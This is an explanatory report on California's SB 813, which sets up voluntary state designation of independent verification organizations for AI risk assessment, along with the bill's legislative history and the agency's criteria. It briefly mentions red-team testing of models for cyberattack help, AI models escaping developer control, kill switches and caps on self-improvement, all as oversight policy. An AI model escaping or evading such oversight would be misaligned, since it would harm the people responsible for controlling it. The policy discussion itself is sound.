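# California's SB 813 and independent verification organizations for AI

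## What SB 813 sets up

SB 813 is a California law that creates an official designation, independent verification organization (IVO), for outside organizations with proven expertise in assessing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Sen. Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency decides which organizations qualify. AI companies do not have to hire an IVO, and McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

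Companies that build AI systems do much of their own safety testing. Businesses can already buy outside assessments, as CIO Dive noted in its coverage of the signing. But California has had no official way to identify competent assessors, and a buyer without technical staff has little chance of doing so alone. SB 813 is meant to fill that gap. In his signing statement, quoted in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Newsom linked the law to recent AI incidents and called on the federal government for "robust, national regulations".

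The law is under 1,700 words long and occupies sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code. Its official text is on the Legislature's website, California Legislative Information, as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* links to every version on that site, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the chaptered version, which is the final text that the Secretary of State files after the governor signs. The bill changed a great deal in the Legislature, and a fair number of published accounts describe versions that never became law, so it is worth checking which version a writer used.

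### Assessing risk and auditing compliance

Section 8898 defines the bill's terms. "Agency" means the Government Operations Agency, a large administrative arm of the state that includes the Department of Technology and is not a specialist AI regulator. AI means any engineered or machine-based system that can work out from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it covers résumé-screening programs as well as the largest language models.

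An AI auditor is a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation that conducts covered AI audits for someone else. A covered AI audit is an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying the metrics and methods those assessments rely on.

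These two activities are easy to confuse. An example of each needs a state law to comply with, and the obvious one is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. SB 53 applies to developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing power to train. According to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025), it requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services and protects whistleblowers. Developers with gross annual revenue above $500 million have fuller disclosure duties, mainly to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

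In a covered AI audit of a company subject to SB 53, a compliance auditor would read the company's incident log, interview the staff who file the reports, and check whether a particular incident was reported to the Office of Emergency Services. A risk assessor would instead try to get the company's newest model to help plan a cyberattack, then estimate how often the safeguards fail and how much damage a person of ordinary skill could do with the model's help. The company might do well in either review and badly in the other.

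Under SB 813, organizations earn a designation for expertise in risk rather than legal compliance, a distinction the press often missed. CIO Dive said that SB 813 establishes how verifiers can assess AI for compliance with state law, and StateScoop described the new legislation as a whole in much the same terms. AB 1405, a companion law that Newsom signed on the same day, covers compliance audits and sets up a registry of AI auditors.

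SB 813 is unclear about whether an IVO must do compliance work. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits (the text omits the word "AI" here, presumably by accident). Read literally, these definitions allow only an organization that does compliance work to become an IVO. Yet section 8898.4 says the chapter does not require an IVO to conduct compliance audits "in order to register with the agency". The sensible reading is that an organization that only assesses risk can qualify, but the agency would help applicants by settling the question in its criteria.

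### The agency's job

Most of the law lists tasks for the agency. It must write the application requirements for organizations that want the designation, the criteria for granting it, and the procedures for suspending or terminating it. It must publish its requirements and criteria on its website, review them regularly, and revise them as law, technology and industry practice change. While drafting, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must report their findings to the Legislature.

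Every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation, an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a report on its standards and methods, changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and anything in its application that has changed. The law does not require the report to include the results of any assessment, so the state could receive all of these reports without learning from them whether any particular AI system is dangerous. SB 813 also does not give an IVO a right to see a company's models or records, so its access will depend on what the company agrees to show.

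The law as signed has no commission, but readers who look it up may find one described. GovBuddy's page carries the correct text below a summary, dated 15 September 2026 and labeled as verified, in which a California AI Standards and Safety Commission oversees AI development, charges fees and has IVOs carry out risk mitigation plans. CalMatters' *SB 813*, a record of the bill's successive digests, shows that the commission appeared in earlier drafts and was later removed. A California Assembly committee analysis describes another such draft, in which the commission would have published minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. Under the signed law, the agency writes criteria for verifiers, and these do not set a safety level that AI systems have to reach.

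### What stays voluntary

Section 8898.4 lists what the law does not do. Most importantly, it does not make engaging an IVO or undergoing a covered AI audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore wrong. StateScoop made a similar mistake in referring to California's "new audit requirements", though the same article notes that a law Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed in July 2026 does mandate annual independent audits for major frontier AI developers.

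SB 813 does not make IVOs part of SB 53's oversight either. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 one year on, describes that law as relying on frontier companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. An IVO may do some of that checking if a company invites it to, but SB 813 does not require companies to hire one, and no clause assigns IVOs to examine SB 53 frameworks.

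Section 8898.4 also bars the state from endorsing any AI system, and the agency must post a prominent notice on its website saying that publishing its criteria does not mean it recommends any system or model. Newsom has since described the law as a framework for "certifying" IVOs. That term applies to the verifiers, not to the AI systems they review, so a company that advertised its product as state-approved because an IVO had reviewed it would be misdescribing the law.

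Finally, the law creates no liability *solely* for failure to comply with a standard under the chapter. The adverb matters. A person whom an AI system has harmed can still sue on whatever grounds California law already provides, and SB 813 gives the developer no immunity. What the injured person cannot do is win merely by pointing to a standard that the developer did not meet. (An audit that followed such a standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit of this kind, without being conclusive.)

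The main objection from industry was that SB 813 and AB 1405 would create a California-specific auditing regime while national and international standards were still taking shape. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills for this reason. OpenAI supported both. The objection looks weak against SB 813 alone, because the scheme is voluntary and the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. It is stronger against AB 1405, which prohibits some conduct.

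### The dates

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main deadline falls a year later. Governor Newsom has since told the agency, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (signed 18 September 2026), to finish its drafting under SB 813 eight months before the statutory date. He also brought forward the preparation of the AB 1405 registry.

| Date | What is due | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
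| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect | SB 813 |
| 1 May 2027 | Agency posts application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs | Executive order |
| 1 December 2027 | Agency completes the first stage of its work on the auditor registry | Executive order |
| 1 January 2028 | Statutory deadline for the application requirements, criteria and removal procedures | SB 813 |
| 1 January 2029 | Auditor registry is due; from this date only registered persons may conduct covered AI audits | AB 1405 |
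| No date | Agency designates the first IVO | None |

The deadline in the last row, 1 January 2028, is only for the forms, the criteria and the removal procedures that the agency must produce. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), written a few days before the signing, incorrectly reported that the bill required the agency to certify verification organizations by then. The text sets no deadline for designating an IVO and never orders the agency to designate one. The power to do so has to come from the definition of an IVO and from the duty to write criteria for becoming one. The agency could approve its first applicant in the summer of 2027, soon after it posts the criteria, or reach 2029 without approving any and still have met every date in the statute. SB 813 also covers AI systems of every size and does not limit assessments to the period before launch, so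 the article's description of the verifiers as testers of frontier models before release is too narrow.

The dates in the executive order are also less binding than the statutory ones. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, so an applicant will have no claim under it if the web page is still empty on 2 May 2027. Newsom will have left office by then. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, could keep the earlier date or drop it, but only the Legislature can move the statutory deadline of 1 January 2028.

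### Since the signing

The agency's one substantial public step since September concerns what might follow SB 813. In the same executive order, Newsom asked the agency for recommendations on strengthening the state's AI safety laws, and three of his four topics would make some use of IVOs mandatory. The first would require large frontier developers to embed IVOs in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations. The second was independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that frontier companies must file. The third was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works.

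The agency's report came out on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These recommendations are not law and do not alter SB 813. The application requirements and criteria for IVOs are still to come.

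Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, praised the report's treatment of IVOs but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who pays a verifier and who selects it. His comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions. Under a voluntary scheme the developer presumably does both, which is harder to defend once the assessment is compulsory. In the same collection, Becerra promised to move quickly with the Legislature on independent verification and added that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

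Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted legislation drawing on the report, and that Newsom planned another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed. McNerney has a proposal for state safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations. The new Legislature takes office on 7 December. If it makes verification compulsory, the criteria the agency is now drafting for a voluntary scheme could determine who may inspect the largest AI companies.

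## How the bill changed from a liability shield to voluntary designation

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill to make occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven. On 26 March 2025, McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems and for certification to protect companies from lawsuits. Over the next 17 months, he removed the legal protection, added a state commission, gave it safety standards to write, and then removed both the commission and the standards, leaving only voluntary designation. CalMatters' record of the bill contains each version and its committee analyses.

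### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had already set out the idea behind the bill in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Their scheme divides the work of regulation between a government and private firms. The government sets the outcome it wants, as either a measurable threshold or a principle. It licenses several private regulators in each field and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulator turns the government's goal into technical requirements and holds its customers to them. In banking, for example, a government might set a threshold for consumers' access to credit and let each licensed regulator decide how its banks should meet it.

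Competition is meant to reward regulators that find better or cheaper methods, but it could just as easily reward lenient ones, because companies choose who regulates them. Licensing guards against this by requiring a regulator to show that its approach achieves the outcomes the government sets. The government can suspend, restrict or revoke the license of a regulator that fails. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can measure access to credit, but when the outcome is preventing a rare catastrophe, nobody may know for years whether a lenient regulator's customers were safe or had just been lucky.

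SB 813 never made companies buy anything. Its first AI version offered them a reward instead.

### Fathom and the governor's panel

The liability shield was proposed by Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the bill, which in California means it proposed the bill and campaigned for it from outside the legislature. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, according to the page carrying its *Open Letter*. In *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Andrew Freedman, then its chief strategy officer, traced the proposal to research on how the United States had governed earlier technologies. Under the heading "Private AI Governance", Fathom argued that government could not keep up with AI and that large technology companies should not decide its future alone. It wanted the state to license private standard-setting bodies, called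 multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), that would represent a wide range of interests.

Newsom had meanwhile convened a panel of AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to advise on frontier models. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the panel urged evidence-based regulation, transparency and state investment in safe AI infrastructure. In its final report in June 2025, the panel also favored third-party risk assessment, with legal protection for the assessors.

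Fathom, not the panel, proposed MROs. In its comments to the panel, *Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Fathom cited the panel's passage about policies that would "reconstitute market incentives for companies to internalize societal externalities" and offered MROs as one such policy. The panel had described a goal that Fathom's plan might serve, but it had not endorsed the plan.

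### A certificate as a defense in court

The texts differed most in who would choose the verifiers, what the verifiers would do, and what their work would be worth in court.

| Date of text | Who chooses verifiers | What verifiers do | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify that developers take heightened care | Certificate defeats the claim, unless the harm was intentional |
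| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Certify AI models and applications | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | New state commission | Certify AI models and applications | No special effect |
| 16 June 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess AI against advanced state standards | No special effect |
| 2 July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess AI against advanced state standards | Audit is relevant evidence |
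| 24 and 26 August 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | Audit is relevant evidence |

Under the March 2025 text, the Attorney General would have designated MROs for renewable three-year terms. An applicant had to submit a plan for auditing AI systems and addressing the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and AI models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The Attorney General could evaluate the plan but not change it.

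A certificate from an MRO would have given companies an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true. A careless or reckless defendant could have won by showing that an MRO had certified the system at the time of the injury. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called this "civil immunity" in their April 2025 analysis.

Staff illustrated the point with a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars. A developer sells a certified driving application to a company, which notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from either business, and the most severe consequence for anyone would be the MRO losing its designation. Staff added that a company using a certified system would have a reason not to look for its dangers, because knowing about them might later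 help prove intent.

Consumer groups objected for similar reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that courts already decide whether a defendant acted reasonably, and that a company can already cite its compliance with good standards. The new defense was therefore unnecessary if an MRO's standards were good, and would leave injured people without a remedy if the standards were poor. This was the best argument in the dispute, and the signed law comes close to adopting it by treating an audit only as relevant evidence.

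Committee staff expected a "race to the bottom" because MROs would compete for customers who wanted certificates. Hadfield and Clark's scheme faces the same danger, but in theirs a government checks outcomes. The March text had each MRO audit its own independence every year and send the findings to the Attorney General. Fathom told staff that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy complained that the Attorney General would have to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant met the requirements. The signed law does not require this.

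Supporters thought AI was developing fast enough to justify an unusual arrangement. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced a letter of support whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed a voluntary scheme that avoided heavy regulation, but cautioned lawmakers against settling too early on what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

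### From defense to presumption

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on 29 April 2025, after McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection. The text of 1 May replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, which means that a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the other side produces good enough evidence that it did not.

This change greatly weakened the shield. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would probably have made little difference to a well-prepared plaintiff. It also protected only developers, whereas the March text had covered anyone facing a claim over a certified system. It would not have affected claims that don't require proof of carelessness, such as some product liability claims.

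The bill stalled on 23 May 2025, when the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills' cost to the state, declined to send it to a floor vote. The committee's staff could not estimate the total cost, but they thought the presumption might bring more cases to court and make them more complex. Each eight-hour court day involves about $10,500 in staff costs.

Meanwhile, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October 2025 that Fathom was looking for lawmakers in other states to introduce voluntary third-party testing, with some legal immunity for companies that showed they were following safety standards. Freedman hoped for an AI policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal" (California State Senate, *In The News*).

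California's SB 813 lost its liability clause on 5 January 2026. The Senate's January 2026 floor analysis lists no liability provision in its summary of the bill, but its cost section still refers to the rebuttable presumption because staff had copied the estimate from 2025. The Senate's August 2026 analysis repeats the same paragraph, so a reader who looks only at the costs could wrongly conclude that the presumption lasted until the final vote.

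### A commission, but no reward

The January text renamed the verifiers "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and moved the job of choosing them from the Attorney General to a new eight-member California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the Attorney General's office was the wrong place for a technical judgment. Commission members could not own shares in AI companies, except through funds, or take a job with an IVO within a year of leaving the commission.

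IVOs would still have certified AI models and applications. Each IVO would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, with metrics and target levels. The commission could have revoked an IVO's designation if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to check for. The signed law does not list such harm among the factors to consider in deciding whether to remove an IVO.

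The January text gave companies no reason to take part, because it kept the certificates but removed their legal value. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, said that the framework "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails", and it was right about the incentives. Fathom responded with precedents, including the accounting standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board and the LEED label for environmentally sound buildings. The accounting standards are a weak precedent because US securities regulators require public companies to follow them. LEED is a closer one, since builders seek the label because tenants and buyers value it. SB 813 would have to create similar demand among the customers of AI companies.

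The Senate passed this version on 27 January 2026, by 31 votes to 7.

### Two levels of safety standard

By June, McNerney was working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda who wrote AB 1405 and chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. They planned for her bill to register auditors and his to supply the standards those auditors would apply. The 16 June version of SB 813 moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, cut it to seven members and directed it to write two levels of standards.

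A minimum compliance standard would set out how to tell whether an AI system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of existing state law. An advanced safety standard would identify systems that "substantially exceed" those requirements, follow emerging best practice and achieve demonstrable results. IVOs, which committee staff called "super-auditors" in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, would specialize in the advanced standards.

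This version comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. In the earlier versions, each private verifier proposed its own definition of acceptable risk. In this one, the state would define good performance and independent experts would check for it, though companies could still decline to take part. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supported the bill because of this division of roles. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that a commission could update its standards without new legislation. It also thought the advanced level would give developers who did more than the minimum a credible way to prove it.

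Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, offered to support the bill if the Legislature shared in appointing the commission. McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee.

The Chamber of Commerce was harder to satisfy. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI to set standards for all of them. It said established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. This objection is strong if the commission writes its own standards, but weaker if it mostly adopts existing ones. The June text required the commission to evaluate existing standards and convene working groups, but someone still had to choose among the candidate standards. Committee staff suggested that McNerney add staff or have working groups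 draft the standards.

TechNet complained about conflicting state rules. Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, and a developer operating nationally might face several incompatible lists of best practices. The amendments of 2 July partly addressed this by directing the commission to align its work with existing audit frameworks and to avoid duplicate requirements where practicable. Both instructions remain in the signed law. The amendments also added the clause on audits as evidence.

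Cost was a bigger problem. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff said the ongoing cost was unknown but likely to total tens of millions of dollars, for outside experts, new staff, office space and a website where experts could submit standards. The Business and Consumer Services Agency had opened only on 1 July. The state's Department of Technology also warned that the commission's work would overlap with the department's own duties under SB 53, so two state bodies might give the Legislature competing advice.

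### The last week of August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on 13 August. On 24 August, McNerney removed the commission and both levels of standard, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The most likely reasons are cost and capacity. The Department of Technology is also part of that agency, which should make the overlap with SB 53 easier to manage.

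The new text redefined an IVO as an auditor with expertise in assessing risks, as the signed law does. In June, an IVO had been an auditor with expertise in judging whether systems substantially exceeded the minimum. An advanced safety standard would have given every IVO the same public criteria. Without one, two IVOs could examine the same model, choose different metrics, reach opposite conclusions and both remain in good standing. Removing the standards also removed the advantage that the Alliance for Secure AI had seen in the bill, a credible way for a careful developer to show that it exceeded the minimum.

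The bill changed in two other ways on 24 August. It now explicitly made hiring an IVO optional, which earlier versions had only implied. It also reserved places in the working groups for safety experts and company engineers, who may give the agency some of the expertise that the Chamber had found missing from the commission.

McNerney amended the bill once more on 26 August. The 24 August version had barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the party it assessed, which might have excluded assessors who rely on clients' fees. The final version permits fees at market rates but forbids contingent payment. The July version had reserved a commission seat for the accounting profession, and the 24 August version still listed the profession first among the groups to consult, but the signed law does not mention accountants.

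### Votes and late endorsements

The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0 the same day. The bill was by then much smaller, and none of the seven senators who had voted against it in January did so again.

The Senate's final analysis lists Anthropic, Encode and Fathom in support and only the Business Software Alliance in opposition, down from nine opponents in the January analysis. The others had not necessarily changed their minds. The Assembly's floor analysis still quoted the Chamber of Commerce's objections to an earlier version.

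Besides its general complaint about a separate California regime, the Business Software Alliance said that the final text did too little to ensure that IVOs would be competent and credible. Nobody can judge whether this is true until the agency has published its criteria. The Alliance also feared that the clause on audits as evidence would make companies feel obliged to get a voluntary audit, especially as the text did not define the standards it referred to.

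In a letter quoted in the Senate analysis, Anthropic distinguished compliance from risk more clearly than most of the press did. It said IVOs can test the models themselves and "check the homework" of the developer. The company called the bill a "simple but important step" and said more was needed to make developers put safeguards in place and have independent experts evaluate them.

Anthropic's broader policy proposals went further than the bill. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing-power threshold, and for a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. A framework that Anthropic published alongside his essay also proposed public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. SB 813 creates a way to recognize evaluators but does not fund them.

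OpenAI endorsed the bill on 9 September, ten days after it passed and on the day Newsom signed it. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, explained the decision in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI would have preferred Congress to require independent technical assessments, because a federal law could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Since Congress had not acted, he wrote, California could help to establish those rules. If enough states adopted similar safeguards, Congress could later write them into federal law. He called this approach "reverse federalism", and it resembles Freedman's hope for a national policy without a federal one. OpenAI endorsed three other California bills at the same time. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to support some of the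 four, and said that it had reconsidered after the recent jump in what AI models can do.

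## How the state agency writes the criteria

SB 813 sets out what the Government Operations Agency is to produce by 1 January 2028 and leaves most of the method to the agency. GovBuddy's copy of the chaptered text shows that the law words some tasks much more firmly than others.

| Task | How firm the duty is | Own deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Survey existing standards and practices | Must "identify and consider" them | 1 January 2028 |
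| Consult outsiders | Must, but only "as appropriate" | None |
| Convene working groups | Must | None |
| Draft application requirements, criteria and removal procedures | Must | 1 January 2028 |
| Align the draft with existing audit standards | "To the extent practicable" | 1 January 2028 |
| Avoid duplicate compliance work | "To the extent practicable" | 1 January 2028 |
| Publish the requirements and criteria | Must | 1 January 2028 |
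| Report the working groups' findings to the Legislature | Must | None |
| Review and revise | Must, "regularly" | No set interval |

The survey must cover standards from government agencies, standards organizations, AI auditors, AI companies and independent experts, so a developer's own testing protocol belongs in it alongside an international standard. The duty to consult is looser, because the law lists nine kinds of outside group, from startups to labor groups, and lets the agency choose among them. The list includes IVOs, although none will exist when the agency writes its first draft.

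The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If one company's engineer proposes a method that suits that company's models, a rival's engineer will probably object. But all the companies would like assessments to be quick, cheap and limited to what they are willing to show, and only the safety experts are likely to push back on those points. SB 813 does not set how many experts and engineers must take part or require members to disclose their financial interests. Organizations that plan to apply for designation could also join. The agency could reduce these problems by publishing each member's employer, interests and written proposals.

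The report to the Legislature has no deadline, so lawmakers might not learn what the working groups thought until after the criteria are in use. SB 813 also doesn't require the agency to publish a draft for comment, although another state law probably does.

The July 2026 amendments added the two duties that apply only "to the extent practicable." The agency must consider existing standards in every case, but it may depart from one that does not work for AI. The agency would be wise to record its reasons, because "practicable" means feasible, so inconvenience alone would not justify a departure.

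To avoid duplicate work, the law requires the agency to accept reports and audits prepared for similar requirements if they also satisfy this law's requirements. In the July version of the bill, those requirements included safety standards for AI systems, so the clause would have helped developers. The signed law has no such standards, and the clause now mostly helps applicants. For example, an organization that has already passed an outside review of its independence could submit that review instead of paying for another.

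The July amendments also replaced reviews "at least annually" with regular reviews. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the aim was to keep the commission from constantly reviewing. That was sensible for a body with dozens of standards to maintain, but the agency has one set of criteria in a fast-moving field and could reasonably go back to reviewing them every year.

### Standards the agency could borrow

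Industry groups have pressed California to use existing standards since the first version of the bill to address AI. In 2025 TechNet recommended the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Standards Institute, and said the state's air quality and motor vehicle regulators had used such bodies successfully. The Business Software Alliance also wanted the state to use existing accreditation processes, according to CalMatters' record of the bill.

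Several of the likely candidates come from ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both leave certification to separate bodies that check companies against the standards, and accreditation bodies check those certifiers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publish the other candidates.

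| Standard | Who has to meet it | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | The body is competent and impartial enough to inspect |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | The body can reliably certify against set requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | The body's auditors know enough about AI to apply ISO/IEC 42001 |
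| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that develop, provide or use AI | The organization has policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organization, voluntarily | Nothing official, because NIST does not certify users |
| Accountants' attestation standards | Accountants who report on another party's claims | The accountant followed set rules on independence, evidence and reporting |

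ISO/IEC 17020, 17065 and 42006 set requirements for the verifier. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework apply to the developer, which shows that it follows them largely through policies, risk registers and meeting records. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a dangerous model, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how a particular model behaves. A developer's compliance with these two documents is therefore no evidence that its verifier is good, though an IVO should understand both.

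ISO/IEC 17020 fits SB 813 best. It allows inspectors to use professional judgment to decide whether something meets general requirements. A risk assessor will often have to do this because there is no agreed limit on, for example, how much help a model may give a would-be bomb maker. ISO/IEC 17065 depends on someone having already written the requirements a product must meet, and SB 813 no longer provides any. The ISO/IEC 17065 rule that the people who evaluate a product may not also make the final decision to certify it would still be useful.

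ISO/IEC 42006 is probably the least useful of the verifier standards, although its title is the most promising. It prepares auditors to check management systems, which is closer to compliance auditing than to risk assessment.

The attestation standards allow accountants to give an opinion only when the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant could readily examine a developer's claim that it tested every model before release, but would struggle to examine a claim that a model is safe. The standards also rely on states to license accountants and on other firms to review their work periodically, and AI assessors have no such system.

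None of these standards shows whether an applicant can find a dangerous capability that a developer has missed. The agency could test this by giving every applicant the same model with a hidden flaw and seeing who finds it. Testing laboratories do something similar under their standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to compare their results with other laboratories' results where possible, often by testing identical samples.

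Alignment with international standards will also matter if other governments recognize verifiers. Illinois's new law requires auditors of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have a federal center license IVOs and set their qualifications. A verifier that met California's criteria through a recognized international standard would have less to redo for a federal license than one that had met California-only requirements.

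### Fixed requirements or judgment

Suppose two organizations apply. One is an accounting firm with 300 employees, spotless records and nobody who has tested a frontier model. The other is a group of nine researchers who found a serious flaw in a widely used model last year but have no written complaints procedure. Under fixed requirements, the agency might well admit the firm and reject the researchers, whereas an official judging each case could do the reverse.

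With fixed requirements, applicants know what to prepare, and staff without AI expertise can apply them. Fixed requirements also leave less room for favoritism. In 2025 the California Board of Accountancy warned that AB 1405, as then written, would produce inconsistencies in who performed audits and how, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Officials who judged IVO applications case by case could cause the same problem. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 wanted auditors to be "standards-bound professionals" with recognized credentials.

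Formal credentials barely exist for AI risk assessment. No degree or license shows that its holder can get past a model's safeguards. A list of approved methods written in early 2027 could also be out of date before the statutory deadline. The law refers to "demonstrated expertise", which suggests that past work should count for more than certificates.

The agency can combine approaches. It can set fixed rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and cybersecurity, where good practice is well established, and have outside experts judge technical skill against a published scoring guide. The agency would then probably reject the accounting firm until it hired some testers. The researchers would have to write a complaints procedure, which is much easier than hiring testers.

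### One designation or several

SB 813 describes a single kind of IVO. It does not specify whether the agency may limit a designation to one field, such as biology, cybersecurity or children's products.

The fields require different skills. A biologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone culture a pathogen could not easily take over from a child psychologist judging whether a chatbot encourages a lonely 12-year-old to depend on it, or the reverse. The Chamber of Commerce's doubts about the range of expertise on a seven-member commission apply to most verifiers too. A general designation could mislead a school district into hiring a cybersecurity firm to assess a tutoring program.

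Separate designations would mean more criteria to write and, in some fields, perhaps only one or two applicants. They could also leave gaps. For example, a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network and alter drug doses poses both cybersecurity and medical risks, and a specialist in each field might leave the hard part to the other. Fields can also overlap with other regulators' work. The summer 2026 versions of two bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have had the Attorney General set professional standards for auditors of those products.

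A single designation with a published scope would avoid most of this. Every IVO would meet the same rules on independence and security, and the agency's website would list the kinds of risk each had shown it could assess. Accreditation bodies already define the scope of each accreditation, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made auditors state which types of AI system they were enrolling to audit. The agency would still need a rule for general-purpose models, such as requiring an IVO to name any major risk outside its scope that it had not assessed.

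### A high bar or a low one

Strict criteria would make the designation valuable. Fathom predicted a "race to the top" in which developers would gain customers by earning an IVO's verification, but that can happen only if customers trust IVOs. One incompetent IVO that approved a dangerous product would damage the reputation of the rest, and one that leaked a frontier model could do much more harm.

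But criteria that are too strict could leave the state with almost no IVOs. In their letter against AB 1405, the trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and short of resources. Good assessments are also expensive. The Next Web reported that a single investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cost $400,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. OpenAI paid for the tokens. If the agency required applicants to be able to fund such work themselves, it would probably exclude most nonprofits and university groups.

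The shortage would matter more if governments made assessments compulsory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and expected more requirements to follow California's. If 30 companies had to hire one of only three IVOs, prices would rise and assessments would probably become more rushed. Lawmakers would then be under pressure to lower the standards hastily.

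The argument for starting with strict criteria is stronger while the scheme remains voluntary. Companies can release products without waiting for an IVO, so a shortage of IVOs does little harm. The agency can also relax a criterion more easily than it can tighten one and withdraw designations from organizations that no longer qualify. Limiting the scope of each designation would also help, because a team of five biologists could then meet a high standard in biology without needing expertise in credit scoring.

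### Whether the criteria are regulations

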